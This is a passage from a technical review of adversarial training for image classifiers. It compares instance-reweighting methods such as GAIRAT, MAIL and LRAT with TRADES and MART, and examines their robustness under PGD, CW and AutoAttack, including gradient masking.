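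Errors in measuring vulnerability could do more harm in methods that use it to filter the training data. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* filters with a margin-based score, so a vulnerable sample with a misleading score might get no adversarial training.

Vulnerable samples can also be learned less well under ordinary adversarial training, which weights all samples equally, though for a different reason. Fakorede and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who observed that this training increasingly learns the adversarial counterparts of less vulnerable samples at the expense of those of more vulnerable samples.

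### Do different attacks find different samples?

Gao and colleagues argue that no single list of vulnerable samples exists, because PGD and CW look for different errors. PGD tries to lower the probability of the true class, while CW tries to raise a wrong class above it. They therefore define a separate measure for each attack:

$$V^{\text{PGD}} = p_y(x^{\text{PGD}}), \qquad V^{\text{CW}} = p_y(x^{\text{CW}}) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x^{\text{CW}})$$

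Here $x^{\text{PGD}}$ and $x^{\text{CW}}$ are the counterparts that the two attacks produce from the same natural sample. A lower value means a more vulnerable sample. The second measure is MAIL's adversarial margin, computed on the CW counterpart.

Gao and colleagues applied these measures to a network trained with GAIRAT and found that the 10,000 most vulnerable CIFAR-10 training images differed between the two attacks. Their plots of the vulnerable images for an ordinary adversarially trained network also showed that the measures often disagreed.

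This comparison changes the measure along with the attack, and the two measures can rank the same counterparts differently. Suppose one counterpart has a probability of 0.30 for the true class and 0.20 for the likeliest wrong class, and another has 0.35 and 0.60. The first is more vulnerable by $V^{\text{PGD}}$, because 0.30 is less than 0.35, but the second is more vulnerable by $V^{\text{CW}}$, because its margin is −0.25, compared with 0.10 for the first. Some of the disagreement that Gao and colleagues found may therefore come from the measures rather than the attacks.

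The size of the disagreement is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues' plots show more images that the measures disagree on than agree on, but they don't report the overlap. Two lists of 10,000 images could share 6,000 and still leave 8,000 that appear on only one list.

Later evidence points to much closer agreement between attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that, within each network, the rankings of 500 validation images under AutoAttack and under PGD-20 with five restarts were almost identical (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.984). This is relevant to the dispute because AutoAttack includes an attack that, like CW, uses differences between logits. Across 16 networks, the rankings under AutoAttack had an average $\tau$ of 0.82. A baseline based on the difficulty of the unaltered images reached 0.79, so much of a sample's vulnerability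 seems to come from general difficulty.

Pan's networks were trained with fast adversarial training, which usually replaces PGD with a one-step attack, rather than with a method like GAIRAT. Another network had suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still resists the one-step attack but loses most of its robustness to stronger ones. Its ordering of the images matched the others much less closely ($\tau$ = 0.386). A network that resists mainly its own training attack can thus have an unusual set of vulnerable samples. GAIRAT's large gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy suggests that its networks may have a milder form of the same problem, in which case the reweighting would partly cause the disagreement.

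Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, ranked CIFAR images by the smallest alteration that changed the prediction, and also found an "extremely high" correlation between the rankings from different attacks. However, they used ordinarily trained networks, and their two main attacks were PGD and a one-step attack that follows the gradient of the same loss, so the agreement between them is weak evidence about CW.

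When Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT on CW counterparts instead of PGD ones, its accuracy under CW still dropped. This result fits poorly with their explanation, because training on CW counterparts should have helped if the weights had failed only because they came from the wrong attack. They conclude that GAIRAT's weight function works only for PGD. The function's steepness may also be to blame, since it would leave most samples with little weight under any attack.

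### Local reweighting

In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues concede that their method, GAIRAT, does not protect equally well against all attacks, and they leave training on several attacks to future work. Gao and colleagues pursued this with locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), which trains on both a PGD and a CW counterpart of every natural sample and gives each counterpart its own weight.

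For each image in a mini-batch, LRAT first runs a ten-step PGD attack and a ten-step CW attack. It then computes $V^{\text{PGD}}$ and $V^{\text{CW}}$ and turns each into a weight:

$$\omega = \alpha(1 - V)^{\beta}$$

Gao and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so the weight is $2\sqrt{1-V}$. (These are not the step size $\alpha$ of PGD and the bias $\beta$ of MAIL.) Finally, LRAT combines three losses for the image:

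$$\big[C - \omega^{\text{PGD}} - \omega^{\text{CW}}\big]_+ \, \ell(x) \; + \; \omega^{\text{PGD}} \, \ell(x^{\text{PGD}}) \; + \; \omega^{\text{CW}} \, \ell(x^{\text{CW}})$$

The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative value becomes zero. If the two weights add up to less than $C$, the natural sample gets the difference, so the total never falls below $C$. This floor is supposed to stop training from dropping a sample. Gao and colleagues set $C$ to 0.1. They also rescale the weights so that the total per image averages 1 over the mini-batch.

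The cat, truck and ship from the earlier example show how much gentler this rule is. The table also includes a horse that is still classified correctly after all ten PGD steps, with a true-class probability of 0.95. All weights are shown before rescaling.

| Photograph | True-class probability after PGD | GAIRAT weight ($\lambda = -1$) | LRAT weight for the PGD counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.9997 | 1.67 |
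| Truck | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.90 |
| Ship | 0.18 | 0.018 | 1.81 |
| Horse | 0.95 | 0.000006 | 0.45 |

LRAT gives the ship nearly as much weight as the truck, and even the horse gets about a quarter of the truck's weight.

LRAT is a mild form of "global" reweighting, meaning reweighting between images, with a second attack added. Gao and colleagues say it reweights only within each pair, among the versions of one image, but the total weight in their formula still varies from image to image. Suppose the CW attack leaves the truck and the horse with the same true-class probabilities as PGD does, and the most likely wrong class has probability 0.85 for the truck and 0.05 for the horse. The truck's two weights then add up to 4.54 and the horse's to 1.08, and rescaling over the mini-batch keeps that ratio.

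The floor also has less effect than intended. If a network gives the true class a probability of 99.9% on both counterparts, and the rest to a single wrong class, the two weights add up to 0.15, so the floor adds nothing. At 99.96%, they add up to 0.097, and the natural sample gets a weight of 0.003. Few images are likely to reach such probabilities under attack. LRAT protects resistant samples mostly through the gentle slope of the square root.

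### How well LRAT works

Gao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using a 20-step PGD attack in the tests. All figures are percentages of test images that the network classified correctly:

| Training method | Natural | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
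| LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |

LRAT keeps about a third of GAIRAT's gain under PGD and avoids its losses under other attacks. Compared with ordinary training, it improves robustness only against PGD and CW, the two attacks used in its own training, and performs about the same under AutoAttack. On SVHN, LRAT gained 3.8 points under PGD and 2.6 under CW, but scored 47.65% under AutoAttack, against 47.84% for ordinary training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor, which they attribute to different samples being vulnerable to different attacks.

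They also removed parts of LRAT to see what each contributed:

| Version of LRAT | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD counterparts only | 52.66 | 49.20 | 47.72 |
| CW counterparts only | 50.57 | 51.13 | 47.81 |
| Both, without a floor | 53.52 | 50.71 | 47.80 |
| Both, with the floor on the natural sample | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
| Both, with the floor on the PGD counterpart | 53.33 | 50.60 | 48.90 |

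The PGD-only version's results resemble GAIRAT's on a smaller scale. It scores 1.5 points higher than ordinary training under PGD, but 0.5 lower under CW and 0.9 lower under AutoAttack. Adding CW counterparts eliminates the drop under CW but not the one under AutoAttack.

Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining recovery to the floor, because both versions with a floor do better under AutoAttack. This is hard to explain if, as the formula implies, the floor rarely takes effect. The differences are about one point, and the reported spread of about 0.2 seems to come from repeating the tests with different random starts, not from retraining the networks. Chance differences between training runs could therefore account for some of the gain, or the code may apply the floor differently from the formula.

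The comparison also lacks a network trained on both counterparts with equal weights. LRAT runs two attacks for each image where ordinary training runs one, and training on CW counterparts could improve accuracy under CW without reweighting. The experiments therefore can't show whether LRAT's gains come from its weights or the second attack.

### VART

Zhao and colleagues propose VART, a method they say uses all vulnerable samples, including a notable proportion that reweighting methods neglect. They also propose INPACT to address the other problem they identify, the missing connections between different pairs. LRAT's results suggest that any gain from a method like VART needs to hold under AutoAttack as well, because including more samples may raise accuracy under the attacks used in training without making the network more robust in general.

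## Gains that disappear under other attacks

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that GAIRAT reached 57.81% robust accuracy under PGD-20 with a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. GAIRAT's natural accuracy was 1.2 points lower. These figures are for the best checkpoint, the saved copy of the network that scored highest under PGD-20.

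Zhang and colleagues also ran a more thorough attack called PGD+, which starts from five random points and takes 40 steps from each. Under PGD+, GAIRAT's lead shrank from 5.9 points to 4.3, and the lead of TRADES with their weights over unweighted TRADES shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4. Both weighted versions still came out ahead, but their smaller leads are a reason to try other attacks.

### GAIRAT and MAIL-AT under AutoAttack

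Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each method and tested it with four attacks. APGD is the part of AutoAttack that runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Training method | Natural | PGD-100 | APGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 50.95 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 53.20 | 48.88 | 44.22 |

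The two weighted methods, GAIRAT and MAIL-AT, each score about six points higher than ordinary training under PGD. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT scores 11.6 points lower than ordinary training, and MAIL-AT scores 0.7 points lower. On the larger WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT leads ordinary training by 9.3 points under PGD but trails it by 8.2 under AutoAttack (40.30% against 48.46%). MAIL-AT scores 47.10% under AutoAttack on the same network.

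Wang and colleagues describe MAIL as the best or second-best method against all four attacks, but this is true only if the reader takes the better of MAIL-AT and MAIL-TRADES for each attack. On both networks, MAIL-AT does worse than ordinary training under CW and AutoAttack.

GAIRAT scores low in several groups' experiments, so one group's code does not explain the result. For a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, Gao and colleagues got 32.57% and Fakorede and colleagues got 32.89%. A second table by Wang and colleagues gives 36.32%, still far below ordinary training. Fakorede and colleagues also tried FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest successful alteration, and got 38.62% for GAIRAT and 48.92% for ordinary training.

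Their tests on other datasets add something that the CIFAR-10 results hide. TinyImageNet, the last dataset in the table, has 200 classes.

| Dataset (ResNet-18) | Attack | Ordinary | GAIRAT | MAIL-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD-100 | 54.74 | 61.37 | 62.16 |
| SVHN | AutoAttack | 45.94 | 37.27 | 41.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-100 | 28.57 | 25.74 | 27.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 24.75 | 17.57 | 22.44 |
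| TinyImageNet | PGD-20 | 23.96 | 17.21 | 24.32 |
| TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 18.06 | 12.92 | 17.61 |

GAIRAT is more robust than ordinary training under PGD only on the datasets with ten classes. On those with 100 or 200 classes, it is less robust even under PGD, the attack used to train it.

### Gradient masking and the scale of the logits

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients fail to lead an attack to nearby alterations that would fool it. The network then looks robust in tests that use those gradients. Wang and colleagues suspected that GAIRAT had this problem, which they called "obfuscated gradients", because its accuracy fell so far under stronger attacks.

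Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found a simple way to expose it. They ran PGD as usual but multiplied the logits by a constant $s$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s z_i}}{\sum_j e^{s z_j}}$$

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes how an attack searches for adversarial images but not which logit is largest, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

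At $s = 10$, GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, while that of ordinary training rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Ordinary training was weakest at the normal scale. An attacker can choose whichever scale works best on a given network, which turns GAIRAT's seven-point lead at the normal scale into a three-point deficit, with 43.89% against 46.73% for ordinary training.

The gradient of the loss shows why the scale matters:

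$$\nabla_x \ell = s \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each term in the sum pushes the image from the true class $y$ toward one wrong class $j$, in proportion to that class's probability. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so its steps depend on the mix of these directions and not the gradient's overall size.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, the runner-up 0.8, and the other eight classes 0. At the normal scale, the runner-up has 22% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so more than three-quarters of the push is toward the other eight, which the image is much less likely to reach. Multiplying the logits by $s = 10$ raises the runner-up's share to 99.7%, so almost all of the push is toward the wrong class that the image is most likely to reach.

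Scaled up this far, PGD behaves much like the CW attack, which pushes only toward the runner-up. The published figures fit this account well. On a WideResNet-32-10, Wang and colleagues measured 45.57% for GAIRAT and 53.38% for ordinary training under CW, close to the 43.89% and 52.61% that Hitaj and colleagues got with scaled logits. (The scores at the normal scale equal those that Zhang and colleagues give for their final WideResNet-32-10 networks, so the two comparisons seem to involve the same kind of network.)

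Ordinary training probably benefits from the larger scale because the networks it produces are more confident. Scaling pushes a high probability closer to one, where the gradient can round to zero. It also makes the attack target a single wrong class, even when another would have been easier to reach.

Extra PGD steps do not reveal the problem, because they follow the same poor mix of directions. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks of 10 to 100 steps and found that the results leveled off, which they took as evidence that PGD had converged. It may well have converged, but to alterations that were not the most damaging available. Croce and Hein had anticipated this kind of failure and given AutoAttack a second loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

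### Attacks that use no gradients

A black-box attack uses only a network's outputs. The Square attack, one of the four in AutoAttack, changes the colors in randomly placed squares and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to an error. SPSA estimates a gradient by comparing the outputs for many slightly shifted copies of the image. These attacks use less information than PGD, so they should normally succeed less often. If one succeeds more often, PGD's gradients were probably misleading.

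Fakorede and colleagues ran this check on a WideResNet-34-10 with CIFAR-10, and allowed Square 5,000 queries:

| Training method | PGD-100 | CW | Square | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 54.45 | 55.17 | 60.12 | 61.05 | 51.90 |
| GAIRAT | 57.09 | 44.96 | 51.97 | 52.15 | 42.29 |
| MAIL-AT | 58.86 | 51.26 | 58.34 | 59.24 | 47.10 |

Ordinary training gives 5.7 points more accuracy under Square than under PGD-100, as expected. GAIRAT gives 5.1 points less, which means that Square's random search finds more successful attacks than PGD's hundred gradient steps. Fakorede and colleagues read this as a possible sign of masked gradients. MAIL-AT is a borderline case, since its scores under PGD, Square and SPSA are within a point of one another.

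However, the strongest single attack on GAIRAT in this table is CW, which uses gradients. GAIRAT's logits therefore still contain plenty of information about which direction an attack should move the input. The cross-entropy loss hides this information by averaging over too many wrong classes. This fault is narrower than in defenses whose gradients are useless to every attack, and it is easier to detect because changing the attack's loss is enough to reveal it.

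### Why weighting has this effect

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, looked for the cause in the logit margins of the training images under attack. After ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the margins formed two groups, one of hard images with margins close to zero and one of easy images with large margins. After training with GAIRAT, MAIL or two similar methods, the margins formed a single sharp peak near zero. Weighting the images had brought the easy ones closer to the decision boundary without moving the hard ones away from it.

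This would also explain the result with scaled logits. When a network's logits are close together, softmax spreads the probability over many classes, which dilutes PGD's direction.

A small logit margin is not proof of weakness by itself. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten would shrink every margin tenfold and change no prediction. The condition that Kanai and colleagues prove therefore has two parts. If $L_k$ limits how fast the logit of class $k$ can change as the image changes, a natural sample is certain to withstand every allowed alteration when

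$$z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k \;\ge\; (L_{\max} + L_y)\,\epsilon$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest of these limits. A network with small margins can satisfy this if its logits also change slowly. The drop under AutoAttack is the evidence that GAIRAT's logits don't change slowly enough.

Their analysis of a simplified training problem helps explain why extra weight on hard images achieves so little. They let the logits of one image start at zero and move freely to reduce its cross-entropy loss, multiplied by a fixed weight $w$. With $K$ classes, after a long time $t$ the margin is approximately

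$$\log\big(Kwt + 1 - (K-1)\log(K-1)\big)$$

The weight appears only inside a logarithm. With ten classes and $t = 100$, the exact solution gives a margin of 6.8 for a weight of 1. Raising the weight to 5 increases the margin to 8.5, but cutting it to 0.001 reduces the margin to 0.1. If a fifth of the images get a weight of 5 and the rest get almost none, the margin rises by only 1.7 for the favored images and falls almost to zero for the others.

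Real training is less extreme than this calculation because GAIRAT starts weighting images only after the burn-in period, when easy images already have large margins, and because all the images share one network. The histograms still show a change in the direction the calculation predicts.

Kanai and colleagues conclude that hard images need a different loss, not a larger multiple of the same one. Their method, SOVR, keeps cross-entropy for samples with large margins and switches to a one-vs-the-rest loss for those with small margins:

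$$\log(1 + e^{-z_y}) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the simplified problem, its margin eventually becomes twice as large as the one from cross-entropy, whatever the weights. In their experiments, SOVR was more robust under AutoAttack than ordinary training, GAIRAT and MAIL. This is evidence that focusing on hard samples need not fail, and it points to neglect of the easy ones as the problem. Fakorede and colleagues similarly conclude that GAIRAT and MAIL greatly reduce the influence of less vulnerable samples.

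### The defense of GAIRAT

Zhang and colleagues excuse GAIRAT's weakness against some attacks by arguing that nobody can expect a defense trained on one attack to stop all existing ones. In an appendix, they report that CW lowers the accuracy of both GAIRAT and ordinary training to around 40%, which they attribute to the mismatch between training on PGD and testing with CW.

The general principle is reasonable, but ordinary adversarial training has the same mismatch, since it also trains only on PGD counterparts. In ResNet-18 and WideResNet results from three research groups, it loses only 1 to 4 points when the test changes from PGD to AutoAttack. GAIRAT loses 15 to 24 points, and MAIL-AT loses 11 or 12. Most of GAIRAT's loss must therefore come from its weights. Gao and colleagues support this with an experiment that trained GAIRAT on CW counterparts, where accuracy under CW dropped even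 though the mismatch was gone.

Later measurements also contradict the appendix. The three groups measured an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 at 49.7% to 51.8% under CW, well above 40%. And if CW had reduced both methods to the same level, GAIRAT would have had no advantage under that attack.

The reply has a more basic problem. CW and AutoAttack search the same region around each image as PGD does, so the training was already supposed to cover any alteration that they find and PGD misses.

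GAIRAT does have one good AutoAttack score, 59.64%, from a WideResNet-28-10 included in the code released with *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Unlike the others, this network trained on 500,000 additional images, and on both PGD and CW counterparts of each image. The PGD counterpart gets GAIRAT's weight $\omega$ and the CW counterpart gets $1 - \omega$. Because the two weights always add up to 1, a resistant image keeps its full influence through the CW counterpart.

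The design thus removes the feature that seems to do the damage, but also nearly all of the benefit. On RobustBench, the unweighted method this network builds on has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, 0.11 points less. That lead is uncertain, because the weighted network was tested with a slightly smaller perturbation limit, 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314).

### Comparing results from different papers

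How far MAIL-AT falls below ordinary training under AutoAttack depends on which paper's baseline is used. For a ResNet-18, Fakorede and colleagues list the same MAIL-AT scores under PGD, CW and AutoAttack as Wang and colleagues, down to the standard deviations. But they list 47.92% for ordinary training under AutoAttack, while Wang and colleagues list 44.90%. MAIL-AT's 44.22% is therefore 3.7 points below ordinary training in Fakorede and colleagues' paper and 0.7 points below it in Wang and colleagues' paper.

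For the larger network, Fakorede and colleagues' MAIL-AT scores under these attacks, reported for a WideResNet-34-10, match Wang and colleagues' scores for a WideResNet-32-10, again to the last decimal. Separate training runs on a different network would be very unlikely to reproduce them all. The deficit under AutoAttack is 1.4 points with Wang and colleagues' baseline and 4.8 points with the other baseline, and part of the 4.8 points may reflect the difference between networks. The same doubt applies to the comparison between PGD and Square for MAIL-AT.

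The choice of checkpoint could explain the gap between the baselines. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary WideResNet-32-10 scored 51.96% under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint and 46.73% at its last, a drop of more than five points within the same training runs. The training recipes do not explain the gap, at least for the ResNet-18, because both groups used the same batch size, starting learning rate, learning-rate cuts and weight decay.

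Newer comparison tables still have this problem. *Robust Alignment* reports an accuracy of only 39.60% for MAIL on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. For CIFAR-100, it lists the same natural accuracy (52.10%) and robust accuracy (24.30%) for SOVR in two tables, one for ResNet-18 and the other for PreActResNet-18.

GAIRAT's deficit is large enough to remain despite all of this. It is 11.6 points with Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 baseline, 15.0 with Fakorede and colleagues', and 16.0 with Gao and colleagues'. We can safely conclude that MAIL-AT doesn't beat ordinary training under AutoAttack, but its exact deficit is unknown.

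### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are now far higher than any of these. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) set the RobustBench record of 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed their network first in June 2026. GAIRAT's 40.30% on a WideResNet-32-10 would rank 86th on the April 2026 leaderboard.

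Bartoldson and colleagues reached the record by working out how robustness grows with network size, the amount and quality of synthetic data, and computing power. Their fitted curves level off below 100%. People also misclassified many of the altered images that their best network got wrong. Some alterations within 8/255 apparently change what the picture shows, so no classifier should be expected to recover the original label.

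Progress on small networks has been much slower. In November 2026, Pan reported 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a new fast method. Under a different strong attack, that method scored 50.44% and a multi-step PGD baseline scored 50.51%. The ordinary ResNet-18 baselines in the GAIRAT and MAIL comparisons scored between 44.9% and 48.6%. A PreActResNet-18 on RobustBench reaches 58.50%, but it was trained on 100 million synthetic images.

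## Comparing a sample with its own adversarial counterpart

GAIRAT, MAIL-AT and LRAT weight classification losses, each of which compares one prediction with the correct label. A within-pair term instead compares the network's prediction on a natural sample directly with its prediction on the adversarial counterpart, and penalizes the network when an attack changes its output. Some methods weight this term rather than the classification loss, and several of them do better under AutoAttack.

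### Logit pairing and the KL divergence

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), an early within-pair method, penalizes the distance between the two sets of logits. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give its loss as

$$a\,\ell(x') + (1-a)\,\ell(x) + c\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2$$

where $x$ is the natural sample, $x'$ its counterpart and $z$ the list of logits. The setting $a$ divides the classification loss between the two images, and $c$ sets the strength of the within-pair term.

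Logits can be far apart even when the predictions are identical. Adding 1 to all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network moves them by a distance of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, but changes no probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

TRADES, the method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues propose, compares probabilities instead. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

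$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p$ is the prediction on the natural sample and $q$ the prediction on its counterpart. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For the two-pixel image from earlier, the attack moves the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.39 and 0.61, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.62 \log\frac{0.62}{0.39} + 0.38 \log\frac{0.38}{0.61} \approx 0.29 - 0.18 = 0.11$$

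If "cat" had started at 0.99 and ended at the same 0.39, the divergence would be 0.88. The divergence also depends on the order of the two predictions, and putting the counterpart's first in this second example gives 2.14.

The KL divergence measures how far a prediction moves, not whether the predicted label changes. In a two-class problem, a drop in the predicted class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label but gives a divergence of only 0.0008, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.60 gives a divergence of 0.46 without changing the label.

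### How TRADES splits the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues start from an exact identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The robust error is the share of samples that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed alteration, including no alteration. The natural error is the share it misclassifies when they are unaltered. The boundary error is the share it classifies correctly when unaltered but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed alteration to push them across.

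The ordinary ResNet-18 in the MAIL experiments had 84.86% natural accuracy and 44.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural error was therefore 15.1% and its measured robust error 55.1%. The difference, 40.0%, is its measured boundary error, so most of the failures were on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\ell(x) + c \, \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

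The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the natural sample. The second term pushes the decision boundary away from the sample, wherever the sample lies. Because the second term doesn't use the label, it also works on unlabeled images.

The training attack also changes, with PGD now maximizing the KL divergence over the allowed alterations instead of the classification loss. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the natural image, so its gradient there is zero, and the algorithm first adds a tiny amount of random noise to give PGD a direction.

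TRADES is based on an upper bound on the robust error, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove for two classes. They extend it to more classes heuristically, by replacing the loss in the proof with a multi-class one.

The coefficient $c$ controls the balance between the two terms. Zhang, Xing and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Coefficient $c$ | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
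|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Robust accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off. Going from 4 to 5 gains 0.4 points under attack and costs 1.2 points of natural accuracy. (Researchers disagree about whether some cost of this kind is inevitable.)

*THAT* (2021) objects that when there are many classes, those with almost no probability make up most of the TRADES loss. Each class's contribution to the divergence is multiplied by its own probability, so this can only happen when there are very many such classes. For example, 999 classes with a probability of 0.0004 each hold 40% of the total probability in a 1,000-class problem, but nine such classes hold less than 0.4% in a ten-class problem, so the objection barely applies to CIFAR-10.

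### MART and the misclassified samples

TRADES applies the same coefficient to every pair. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) questioned this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They pointed out that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes the network classified the natural sample correctly. If it didn't, an attack has no correct prediction to overturn.

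They tested how much these samples matter by training an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training. It misclassified 13% of the natural training images. They set these aside as one subset, and took an equal number of correctly classified images as another. Then they retrained the same network several times, each time changing how they treated one subset and leaving the rest of the training set as it was. They measured robustness with PGD-20:

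| Change to one subset | Applied to misclassified samples | Applied to correctly classified samples |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the unaltered images | Robustness drops sharply | Slight drop |
| Use a one-step attack instead of ten-step PGD | Almost no change | Some drop |
| Add a KL term to the loss | Large gain | Smaller gain |

The first two rows seem to conflict, since misclassified samples need adversarial counterparts but the counterparts don't need to be strong. Weak counterparts are probably enough because the network is already wrong about these images, so even one step in a bad direction produces a large loss.

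The experiment doesn't show that misclassification itself matters, because misclassified images are also harder than average, while most correctly classified ones are probably well inside the correct region. Comparing them with correctly classified images just inside the boundary would separate the effect of misclassification from that of difficulty. The small effect of leaving out attacks on 13% of the training set also doesn't mean that attacks on easy images are unnecessary, as the results in *Robust Alignment* showed.

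Wang, Zou and colleagues based a method called misclassification-aware adversarial training, or MART, on the third row. They first define the error to minimize using conditions that are either 0 or 1. Every sample adds an error if the network misclassifies its adversarial counterpart. A natural sample that is itself misclassified adds another error if the network gives its counterpart a different label from the one it gives the sample. Correctly classified samples don't need this second condition, because any change from their label is a misclassification that the first condition already counts.

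A network can't train on conditions that jump between 0 and 1, so MART replaces them with smooth functions:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(x') + c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is one minus the natural confidence, the probability that the network gives the true class on the unaltered image. It replaces the condition "the natural sample is misclassified". An image with a natural confidence of 0.2 gets a factor of 0.8, and one at 0.99 gets 0.01. The first term is a "boosted" cross-entropy loss on the counterpart,

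$$\mathrm{BCE}(x') = -\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\big)$$

which adds a penalty for a confident wrong class.

Removing either the KL term or the confidence factor from MART clearly lowered robustness, and so did replacing BCE with ordinary cross-entropy. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, MART reached 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20 and 54.87% under CW, while TRADES reached 50.25% and 48.29%.

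Wang, Zou and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA and found it no stronger than PGD. They did not use AutoAttack, and later tests with that attack are less favorable to MART. Fakorede and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained with MART had 54.03% accuracy under PGD-100, 2.5 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training, but 47.61% under AutoAttack, 0.3 points lower than with ordinary adversarial training. In the MAIL experiments, Wang and colleagues measured 48.40% for MART under AutoAttack, compared with 48.10% for TRADES and 44.90% for ordinary adversarial training.

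Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, break the result down by attack for a WideResNet-34-10. MART scored 56.30% under the part of AutoAttack that runs PGD on cross-entropy, but 51.87% under the part that uses a different loss. They conclude that MART masks gradients. The evidence fits a milder form of GAIRAT's problem better, because the Square attack left MART at 58.59% and so was weaker than PGD, unlike in the tests of GAIRAT. The problem again seems specific to attacks that use cross-entropy as their loss.

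### A misclassified sample as a target

A within-pair term trains the model to make its prediction on the adversarial counterpart match its prediction on the natural sample. This works badly when the natural prediction is wrong, which is when the term is strongest in MART.

Suppose the network gives the unaltered cat photograph from earlier a probability of 0.45 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog", and gives its adversarial counterpart 0.30 and 0.60. Matching the two predictions would raise "cat" from 0.30 to 0.45 on the counterpart, but the network would still predict "dog". If the probability of "cat" on the unaltered photograph were only 0.05, the within-pair term could do harm, because once the classification loss had raised "cat" above 0.05 on the counterpart, the term would push it back down.

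Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, make this objection to both TRADES and MART. They ranked test images by loss and split them in half. Stronger attacks lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy much more on the high-loss half. This shows that hard images stay hard under attack, but not that matching the predictions for these images and their adversarial counterparts does damage.

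Their solution is to match the counterpart to a better target. An inverse adversarial example is the natural image after an attack in reverse, which changes the pixels to lower the loss:

$$\check{x}^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(\check{x}^{(t)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\check{x}^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The only difference from PGD is the minus sign. The limit is 4/255, half the usual one. The training loss is then

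$$\ell(x') + c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\check{x})\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

with $c = 3.5$ on CIFAR-10. For the two-pixel image, four levels of change in the helpful direction raise the probability of "cat" from 0.62 to 0.73, and this becomes the new target.

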